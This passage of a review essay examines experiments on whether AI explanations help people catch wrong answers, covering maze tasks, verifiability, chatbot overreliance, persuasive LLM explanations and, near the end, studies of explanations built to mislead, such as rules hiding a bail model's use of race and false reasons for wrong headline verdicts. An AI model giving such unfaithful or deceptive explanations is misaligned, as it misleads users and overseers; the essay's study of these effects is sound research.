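| Medium maze: written directions v. highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Hard maze: written directions v. highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Hard maze: bonus of 1 cent v. 50 cents | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The numbers appear to be differences in log-odds. If so, a person who would accept half the wrong suggestions in hard mazes without an explanation would accept about 15% of them with a highlighted path. In easy mazes the path made no detectable difference, as the account predicts, because people could find the exit themselves with little effort. The written directions ("left, left, up, right, down...") gave the same route, but people had to trace it square by square, and they overrelied about as much as people with no explanation. This is also evidence against a general placebo effect, because if just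 having an explanation made people more willing to accept an answer, the written directions would have increased overreliance.

Another experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Seventy-six participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for doing it with an explanation as well. The offer went up or down after each choice, depending on what they chose. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. A hundred credits were worth ten cents or less, so these preferences involve very small sums.

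The mazes fit the account well, but the researchers chose them partly for that reason. They had earlier begun two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the answer highlighted in the text. The effects did not look large, so they stopped early and did not report the values. They suggest that people could skim even the long passages, so checking took little effort with or without highlights. That may be right, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

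The explanations also made errors unusually easy to find, because a wrong path always crossed a wall and anyone who followed it would see where. In one variant, the path turned blue after crossing the wall, and overreliance fell to zero among the 15 people who saw it. But a system that could identify its own mistakes this way could avoid making them. An explanation for a wrong diagnosis has no equally clear sign of the error, and the person reading it may be short of time. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians said they had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been validated.

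### Whether anyone can check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, claim that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, it can take a very long search to colour a network with three colours so that no neighbours match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by going through the connections. A path through a maze is also easy to check once someone has found it.

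An explanation can also let people check the answer to a factual question. If someone asks when a bridge opened and the AI shows the sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives the date, they can confirm the answer by reading it. When an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend, by contrast, the explanation usually lists the features that raised the risk score, such as the number of earlier arrests. The list may describe the model perfectly, but neither it nor anything else available to the judge at the time could show whether this defendant will reoffend.

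Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 results from earlier research, which shows whether people with AI explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. They did in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. In 21 of the other 24 cases, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but people did as well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern may be too clean, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, and an explanation is easier to see as checkable when you know it helped.

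Fok and Weld also argue that for this purpose it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful. That is true of the maze, where a path that reaches the exit is good however the AI found it. The argument is less convincing for predictions that nobody can verify, because a faithful explanation can still show people that a prediction has an absurd basis, such as the epilepsy model's use of the weekday. Fok and Weld acknowledge this, but treat it as a best case.

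In a pilot study, Jakubik and colleagues asked 121 people to decide on twelve loan applications with AI advice that was wrong for four of them. Some participants also saw the profit or loss that the AI predicted for each decision. This figure looks very relevant, but nobody can check it until the borrower has repaid or defaulted. In the preliminary results, people who saw it followed the advice more than people who saw no explanation or a list of important features, and the increase was largest when the advice was wrong.

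The cost-benefit and verifiability accounts both explain most of this evidence, including why a highlighted path helps in a hard maze and why a feature list rarely helps with a forecast. The written directions didn't help, even though anyone could use them to verify the exit. This is consistent with Fok and Weld's verifiability account, because they treat verification as a matter of degree and require it to be efficient, so the effort of checking matters in their account too.

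Offering people a large reward for a task where nobody can verify the AI's answers would better distinguish the cost-benefit account from the verifiability account. On the cost-benefit account, people who stand to gain more should put in more effort and accept fewer wrong answers. If the verifiability account is right, the extra effort might make them warier of all advice, but it shouldn't make them better at telling which advice is wrong. The bonus in the maze experiment can't settle this, because a determined participant could always solve the maze. Defenders of the cost-benefit account could still say that the cost of verification is infinite where verification is impossible, but that would concede Fok and Weld's main point and make the verifiability account the extreme case of the cost-benefit account.

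Fok and Weld also differ from Vasconcelos and colleagues on questions about Wikipedia passages. According to Fok and Weld, highlighting the answer should help because a highlighted answer is easy to verify, and their table includes an experiment with spoken and visual explanations where it did. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, highlighting should add little if people can find the answer quickly without it. Their abandoned studies lean that way, but the researchers didn't report the numbers, so this is weak evidence.

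### Making people think first

Designers who accept that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit can make checking easier, for example with a button that verifies a claim or with dual explanations that argue both for and against an answer. They can also make it harder for people to accept an answer without thinking. Doctors have long used routines for this, such as pausing to consider other diagnoses, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions.

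In a 2021 study of 199 people choosing changes to meals with an AI's help, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of presenting the AI's suggestions. One design required people to decide before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. The comparison groups either had no AI or saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

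People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the forcing designs than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the forcing designs also made people less likely to follow correct suggestions. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from a general reluctance to follow suggestions, rather than a better ability to tell right ones from wrong ones.

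The gains were larger, on average, for people with a high need for cognition, a personality trait that psychologists measure with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had looked for this difference because a safeguard that helps mainly people who already like to think would widen the gap between them and everyone else. The result makes sense because a forced delay removes the time that people save by not thinking, but doesn't make thinking any easier. However, the maze experiments did not find that the effect of explanations in hard mazes depended on this trait.

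### How long people look

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) also had people answer before seeing the AI's advice, and recorded how long they spent on each explanation. The 283 participants predicted whether each of 15 students at a Portuguese university would graduate or drop out, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's prediction, which was right for 11 of the 15 students. One group got no explanation, and the others saw which facts had influenced the prediction, shown as coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

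As a test, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in some of the explanations to choose the option that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the people shown it, 87% did not follow it. In 45% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's prediction and explanation. People may have missed the instruction because it appeared with the easiest student, where everyone had already given the same answer as the AI and so had little reason to read on. Across the experiment, people took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This explanation fits the results better than the researchers' first suspicion, that participants weren't taking the task seriously, because those who decided fastest were right at least as often as the rest.

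This fits the cost-benefit account, since disagreement is a sign that someone has made a mistake. But it also means people pay the least attention to explanations that support what they already think. For example, the reader who suspects that vaccines harm the climate would probably spend only a few seconds on the carbon monoxide story.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer in 43% of cases. They switched somewhat more often when the AI was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%). Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, which is no better than the 73% they would have scored by copying the AI every time. The odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, and about five times as high with the bar chart. The highlights had no clear effect, although they displayed the same kind of information. Among people without previous experience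 of AI, those who read the text switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them but barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

If people were using the peripheral route, a longer text would persuade them whether or not the answer was right. But the study is weak evidence that this happened. Spillner and colleagues planned this analysis only after seeing the data, and they did not test the subgroup figures statistically. The intervals are also very wide, from about 2 to 22 for the text. More seriously, the text and the bar chart were tested in a second round of the study, which used a different AI model from the round that tested highlights and no explanation. The text may have been more convincing, or the second model's predictions may have been easier to believe.

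### Answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report a more dramatic failure to check. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. Their participants answered seven questions of a type that tempts people into a quick mistake. The best-known question of this type asks the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though ten feels right.

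In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Instructions hidden from participants made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. Those with access consulted it on just over half the questions, and followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

| | Questions answered correctly |
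|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 79.8% figure, which was prominent in Futurism's news report on the research, overstates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway. Without help, participants got more than half the questions wrong, so many who followed the chatbot to a wrong answer would have reached it unaided. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected answers only when people consulted it, which they did on 53% of these questions, it lowered accuracy in those cases by about 27 percentage points, which is still a large effect. The experiments didn't follow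 anyone over time, so they didn't test Futurism's further suggestion that people could be losing the ability to think critically.

The experiments concern chatbot answers in general, not explanations. Every answer came with a rationale, so we can't tell whether the rationale made people more likely to accept it. Shaw and Nave also recorded people's answers but not how much they scrutinised the chatbot's, so someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball problem, read the chatbot's reasoning and found it persuasive would count as having surrendered.

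Another experiment tested more directly whether the effort of checking matters. Half of its 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. A deadline makes checking harder, so the cost-benefit account predicts that people will follow more wrong answers. Participants followed 72.3% of wrong answers under time pressure and 74.6% without it. This looks like a failed prediction, though people who ran out of time may have lowered the first figure, since Shaw and Nave counted a missing answer as incorrect.

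In the other experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its correct ones (92.2% against 87.6%). So they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just trusting the chatbot less. The questions make this easier, because a person can check a proposed answer by adding up the prices. But the experiment raised v and q at the same time, because the money made a correct answer more valuable and the feedback showed people that the chatbot was often wrong. Such feedback is rare outside the laboratory, and a person who accepts a wrong answer there may never find out. Even with the money and feedback, people answered only 45.5% of questions correctly when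 the chatbot was wrong, against 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

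## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

Some researchers have compared people who saw only an AI's answer with people who also saw an explanation, whereas Shaw and Nave attached a rationale to every chatbot answer.

### Results from before language models

Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and co-authors found that explanations made of features or rules often fail to improve people's decisions beyond what the AI's prediction achieves alone, according to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026).

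The second finding follows fairly naturally from the first. Let s be the share of the AI's answers that are right. When people have only two options, such as "correct" and "incorrect":

- change in accuracy = s × (change in the rate of accepting right answers) − (1 − s) × (change in the rate of accepting wrong answers)

If both rates rise equally, the effects on accuracy cancel out when half the AI's answers are right, as in the earlier invented example. If 70% are right, a rise of 5 percentage points in both rates adds only 2 points to accuracy, which an experiment can easily miss. A designer could also get those 2 points without explanations, by persuading people to trust the AI more.

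Researchers developed these methods mostly for systems whose explanations are saliency maps and feature scores. A language model's explanation is an argument in ordinary prose, so a reader may notice that a step doesn't follow, which is hard to do with a bar showing how much "income" affected a prediction. But a language model can write an equally fluent argument for a wrong answer.

### Exam answers with and without reasons

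Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They recruited high school graduates because they wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong. Participants earned 3 dollars plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

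The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The first group saw only the answer.
- The second also saw DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace.
- The third saw a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini.
- The fourth saw a supporting justification. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it after receiving the answer and an instruction to explain why it was correct.
- The fifth saw what the researchers call a dual explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

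The last column of the table applies the formula for sensitivity (d′) to the first two columns. The other figures are the published ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
| Supporting justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 0.57 |
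| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 0.39 |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative". In their results, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer, which contradicts the claim in their introduction that traces and justifications both significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In a footnote, they attribute the answer-only result to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other four groups had the same limitation.

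False trust also depends on how many right answers people accept. It fell when people saw the justification because they accepted many more right answers (74.0% instead of 60.4%), even though they also accepted more wrong ones. A designer who wants to know how often an explanation will lead people into error should therefore look at both the second and third columns of the table.

The second column supports the researchers' conclusion only in part. Acceptance of wrong answers was about 4 points higher with the justification than with the answer alone, and practically the same with the trace. Even the direction of the trace's effect is uncertain. Since half the answers were wrong, the rate can also be worked out from two other published figures:

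- wrong answers accepted = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

Palod and colleagues give slightly different figures for right answers accepted in another table, perhaps because it covers a slightly different set of responses. With those figures, the formula gives 53% for the answer alone, 58% for the justification, 55% for the trace, 52% for the summary and 47% for the dual explanation.

Such small differences could easily be due to chance. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points, which is as large as the gap between the dual explanation and the answer alone. Acceptance of right answers was about 14 points higher with the trace and with the justification. These increases are roughly twice their standard error, so they are somewhat more credible. Both calculations treat the judgements as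 independent, but each person made several, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons in their results section, although their introduction uses the word "significantly".

The experiment doesn't show that the dual explanation helps people distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than the trace does, although the researchers write that only the dual explanation genuinely improved this ability. Sensitivity was about as high with the trace, and accuracy was identical. The main difference was that people who saw the trace accepted about 65% of all answers, while people who saw the dual explanation accepted 57%, the same as people who saw only the answer. The dual explanation is therefore the better choice where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

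### Who benefited, and what they found helpful

Before seeing each answer, participants reported whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Those who said they couldn't solve it judged 46.7% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer. They did better with a trace (58.9%), a summary (57.0%) or a dual explanation (56.7%), but only slightly better with a supporting justification (51.2%). Those who thought they might solve it with more time did best with the dual explanation, judging 64.0% of answers correctly, compared with 47.4% when they saw only the answer.

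People who claimed to know the solution did best with only the answer (80.0%) and worst with the dual explanation (61.5%). This reversal may mean very little, because few participants can have known the solutions to such hard problems, and the 61.5% could come from just 13 judgements, 8 of them correct. If the effect is real, arguments on both sides plausibly unsettled people who were already right.

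After judging each answer, people also said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. They said yes for 83.0% of the supporting justifications, 72.4% of the dual explanations, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. As in Bhambri and colleagues' study, people felt best informed about the model when they read a tidy argument written by a different model.

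People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). Palod and colleagues infer that people get worse at detecting wrong answers as explanations become more convincing. But people rated the trace only after deciding about the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer, or unhelpful because they had rejected it.

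### More persuasive wording

If explanations work mainly by persuading, more persuasive ones should make people follow the AI more and make worse decisions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues registered both hypotheses before running an experiment with 320 people. GPT-4o predicted from a short profile whether a pupil would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain amount. Participants saw the prediction alone or with an explanation, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The text appeared word by word to discourage skimming. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

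The explanations did not detectably change accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the increase was clearest with neutral explanations, smaller with persuasive ones, and seemed to taper off with extremely persuasive ones. Participants may have found the exaggerated and manipulative language in the extremely persuasive explanations unconvincing. They also took longer to decide after reading those explanations.

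GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases, so following it more often should have made people more accurate. By the formula above, accuracy stays the same only if the rate of following wrong predictions rises more than twice as much as the rate of following right ones. An unplanned analysis by Marusich and colleagues gives some evidence of such a pattern. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but much of the additional reliance among people who also saw explanations was on wrong predictions. However, reliance rose only modestly overall. Even if it had risen equally for right and wrong predictions, accuracy would have improved only slightly, and the experiment might have missed the gain. The analysis therefore suggests that explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but the evidence for this is weaker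 than the evidence that explanations made people follow the AI more often.

On the verifiability account, no wording could have helped much here, because nothing in a pupil's profile establishes whether the pupil will pass.

An experiment with experienced judges reportedly had a similar result. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes evaluators who screened real submissions to a social innovation challenge run by MIT Solve. An AI's recommendations improved their decisions when given without reasons. When the AI added a written rationale, evaluators followed its recommendations more often but didn't decide better, and they challenged fewer of the wrong recommendations. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 228 evaluators and nearly 50 submissions. The decisions of four human experts served as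 the right answers. Both accounts are brief, secondhand and without detailed figures, so the experiment adds only modest support, but it does suggest that the problem isn't confined to crowd workers who know little about the task.

### Questions without a clear right answer

*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) asked 124 people to classify short news texts as left, centre or right. Each person classified three texts, rated their confidence, saw a label from GPT-4 with an explanation, and classified the texts again. Half the participants saw a one-sentence explanation, and the other half saw three points. The reference answer was the political leaning that the website AllSides assigns to the text's publisher.

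People became more confident after seeing the AI's label and explanation (p < 0.001), whether or not the label matched the publisher's. The odds that they changed their classification were about three times as high with the detailed explanation as with the brief one. For example, if 10% of people changed their classification with the brief explanation, about 25% would with the detailed one, rather than 30%, because the odds triple and not the probability.

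Wang and colleagues describe this as the influence of the explanation, but their design can't separate it from the influence of the label. No group saw a label alone, so people might have become more confident just from learning the AI's label or rereading the text. For 8 of the 60 texts, GPT-4 also gave different labels with the brief and the detailed explanation. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

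It is also unclear how many of the labels that differed from the publisher's were mistakes. Two trained annotators who classified the 60 texts matched the publisher's leaning on 90.0% and 81.7% of them, and most of their disagreements were about whether a text was slightly slanted or neutral. A participant who changes "centre" to "left" after reading three reasons may have noticed a slant she had overlooked or accepted one that isn't there. The experiment is therefore better evidence that detailed explanations change people's judgments than that they make those judgments worse.

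### The formats people prefer

Some explanations may help more than others, so designers could offer several and let people choose. In the study where 50 participants disagreed so much about which steps of a trace mattered, Lim and colleagues also asked them which format they preferred overall. The table shows how well people checked traces in each of the four most popular formats. A false alarm means that someone reported an error in a correct trace.

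| | Preferred overall | False alarms | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan followed by its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A reusable template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

People's overall preferences were nearly evenly split, but the most popular format, the plan, was among the worst for locating errors. People shown a plan missed the faulty step in more than 40% of the traces that contained one. They rated plain steps highest for ease of understanding and for how far they would rely on the reasoning. These ratings were a better guide to which formats helped them find errors than their overall preferences were.

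Lim and colleagues give more weight to the false alarms. They note that participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, although it produced the most false alarms. But each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, and only about half of those traces were correct, so the false alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent two false alarms and five. People also located 90.5% of the errors planted in that format, so their preference for it was reasonable.

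The gap of almost 40 points between plain steps and the plan is harder to attribute to chance. It might still reflect where the researchers put the errors, since they couldn't plant exactly the same error in every format. They also planted one distinct error in each faulty trace, such as a miscalculation or a premise that contradicts the problem. Wrong answers from a language model can have subtler causes, and a format that exposes a miscalculation may not expose those.

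### Explanations compared with confidence figures

A designer can also show the model's confidence instead of its reasons. Palod and colleagues report that a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability but did not improve their decisions. If the scores are accurate, people can expect about one in five answers scored at 80% to be wrong, but they can't tell from the score which ones.

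*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of support in three experiments with students of science and technology. The first two used visual puzzles called RAVEN matrices, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel from eight options.

In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: on their own, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. The explanation was either text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but the explanation didn't raise it further (48.8%). Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation (p = 0.010).

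An early abstract of this research called the pattern a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. The revised paper does not use the phrase, and its more cautious wording suits the evidence. The explanation always came last, so people may have felt surer simply because they had spent longer on the puzzle. No group received a third look without an explanation for comparison.

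The second experiment gave each group of 20 people a different kind of support. Everyone attempted ten hard puzzles, and the groups with AI support received six right answers and four wrong ones. People without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and people with it solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability the AI assigned to each option to the AI's answer made no detectable difference.

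Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one. This is a stricter test than whether people reject a wrong answer, because they may then choose another wrong panel. People corrected 16.2% of the errors when they saw written explanations and 37.5% when they saw probabilities, but the test across all the conditions with AI support was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). A more serious weakness is that the written explanations came from Claude and the probabilities from DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle. Each group received puzzles on which its own model had made four mistakes, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to correct than the other's.

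The researchers also calculated how many puzzles would have been solved if a simple rule had chosen between DCNet's answer and the participant's. The rule accepts DCNet's answer if its two highest probabilities are more than 10 percentage points apart, and otherwise keeps the participant's answer. It would have solved 69.5% of the puzzles, compared with the 60.5% that the same participants solved when they saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. This suggests that people didn't fully use the helpful information in the probabilities. But nobody has tested the rule on new participants, who might work differently if they knew a computer would sometimes overrule them.

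### Where explanations did help

Cohen and colleagues' third experiment had the opposite result. They gave 80 people ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of them right and four wrong. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw ChatGPT's explanation, an explanation written by experts, or the model's confidence in each option. "Right answers accepted" is the share of the AI's right answers that people chose.

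| | Right answers accepted | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Confidence in each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT's explanation helped people accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones. They also scored above the 60% they would have got by copying the AI, which rarely happens. In an earlier experiment by Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson (2025), described by Marusich and colleagues, people answered LSAT questions better with a language model's help than without it, but still did slightly worse than the model alone.

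About two thirds of the improvement over the answer alone came from accepting more right answers. Acceptance rose by 26.7 points on the 60% of questions the AI got right, adding 16 points to accuracy, and recovery rose by 20 points on the other 40%, adding 8. The advantage in accuracy over every other group was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The evidence for recovery alone is less certain, because the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, and one of the two is probably an error. Even with the explanation, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

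Cohen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ from those on the puzzles because the LSAT tests verbal arguments. Somebody who reads that an option "assumes what it needs to prove" can check this against the passage. To use a text about shapes, people first have to translate each sentence into a picture. Cohen and colleagues stress that they can't isolate the cause, because the experiments also differed in the model, the quality of the explanations and other respects.

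The researchers also gave the models different instructions, which is perhaps a more important difference. For the visual puzzles, they asked Claude to choose the best option and explain its logic in three or four lines. For the LSAT questions, they asked ChatGPT to comment on every option in one or two sentences, and they showed people the text unedited. A participant who doubted the AI's choice could therefore read about the alternatives, including the right one. This made the text more like Palod and colleagues' dual explanation than a justification. Researchers could test whether the comments on the alternatives were what helped by giving people the same LSAT answers with a comment on only the chosen option.

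The quality of the opposing argument would still matter. In one of Palod and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 had solved an integral correctly. DeepSeek V3 argued for doubting the answer by listing mistakes somebody could make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong, without claiming that the solution contained any of them. If a model can only speculate like this about right answers but finds the actual flaw in wrong ones, people can learn from comparing the two sides. If it speculates about both, the opposing argument will only make people warier of every answer.

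Confidence figures were much less useful for spotting wrong answers on the LSAT questions than on the visual puzzles. ChatGPT often assigned a very high probability to its answer even when it was wrong, so the figures gave people little warning. On the visual puzzles, DCNet had tended to spread its probabilities over several options. DCNet's figures also came from its output scores, while ChatGPT wrote its own when asked.

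Explanations can also help when they contain something people can check without being able to solve the problem. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) studied people who answered general knowledge questions with a language model's help. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. People can check an answer against its sources, and they can notice a contradiction even if they don't know which of the two statements is false.

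A designer can add sources to every response, but a source helps only if the reader trusts it more than the assistant. In the carbon monoxide story about vaccines, the assistant dismissed the medical website the user had consulted. A contradiction helps only if it occurs more often in explanations of wrong answers than in explanations of right ones, and a model that writes more consistently will produce fewer contradictions. The vaccine story contains none that a lay reader would notice.

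## Experiments with explanations made to mislead

Most of the explanations discussed so far accompanied whatever answer a model gave, but some researchers have made or chosen explanations to mislead people. These explanations give people false beliefs either about the model, by leaving out what it relied on, or about the world, by arguing for something untrue.

### Leaving out race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, ran an early experiment of this kind with law students. It concerned bail, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home or must wait in jail for the trial. The researchers first showed 47 students the 37 facts recorded about each defendant in a set of American court data, and asked which a model should and should not use. The students most wanted the model to leave out race and gender, and to use earlier time in jail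 and earlier failures to appear in court.

The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring both of the facts the students wanted. One of its rules classed African American men who did not pay rent as risky. They also produced three explanations of the model, each a simpler set of rules that gave nearly the same results. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

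| Rules shown | Mention race and gender | Mention jail record and missed court dates | Same result as the model | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model, but their judgments depended on whether the rules mentioned race and gender. The students' written reasons were consistent with this. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race still endorsed a model that used it.

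An explanation that gives the same result as the model for 98.2% of defendants is not necessarily faithful to how the model decides. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a simple case. Suppose that two facts about a person, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. If a model answers "yes" whenever x₂ ≥ 0, an explanation that it answers "yes" whenever x₁ ≥ 0 will always match its answers, even though the model does not use x₁. In real court records the facts are only partly correlated, but the correlation was enough for rules that omit race to imitate rules that use it.

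Each group had only about ten students, so 9.1% is probably one student in 11. The gap between the real rules and the most popular explanation is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 70% and 88% may reflect only one or two students. The experiment also had no group that judged the model without any explanation, so it compares misleading explanations with the real rules but does not show how many students would have deployed the model with neither.

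The six remaining students could explore different explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them would have deployed the model. Letting people ask about what worries them is a sensible safeguard, but this group was very small, and the tool gave them accurate answers about race. A company that wanted to hide its model's use of race would have no reason to offer such a tool.

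Each student in the main test saw a single set of rules and had nothing to compare it with. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), a study of trust in language models' responses, also found that comparison mattered. People who saw one response at a time trusted it about equally whatever kind of explanation it had, including an unfaithful one. When they ranked several responses side by side, false explanations lowered their trust. Outside an experiment, people usually get one response from one assistant, so they mostly lack the comparison that made false explanations less trusted.

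*Trust Me on This* (2026) gave people pairs of answers from systems that look up documents before replying, with one answer objectively better than the other. Participants made a trust judgement about each pair, then made another after seeing the same answers with an explanation added. Even with two answers to compare, they did not always favour the better one.

### Wrong verdicts on news headlines

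Danry and colleagues' experiment with headlines concerns false beliefs about the world, and it separates the effect of a wrong answer from the effect of the reasons given for it. In the version published in 2025, 589 people each rated 20 headlines on a scale from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). An AI then labelled the headline true or false, and was wrong about half the time. One group of 300 participants saw the label with a reason written by GPT-3, and the other 289 saw only the label. Everyone could then revise their rating.

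For example, one true headline reported that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland. The deceptive explanation was that the headline was false because he had visited troops only in Germany.

In Danry and colleagues' experiment, wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Explanations raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.40. These figures compare people who got a wrong label with people who got the right one, not ratings before and after. Danry and colleagues report −1.72 and −0.72 for true headlines, but in their regression those numbers are the differences between the effects on true and false headlines. The effects on true headlines are 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01 for labels and 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.40 for explanations.

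Adding up the terms of the regression gives the average rating in each situation after people had seen the AI's feedback.

| | Right label | Right label with explanation | Wrong label | Wrong label with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

The wrong label caused most of the change in ratings. Adding a deceptive explanation changed the average rating by a further 0.25 points in each row. (The published 0.32 and the −0.40 calculated above are larger because they include the small effect that honest explanations had in the opposite direction.) People who saw only wrong labels still found true headlines slightly more believable than false ones (2.61 against 2.39), but those who also saw deceptive explanations found the false ones more believable (2.64 against 2.36).

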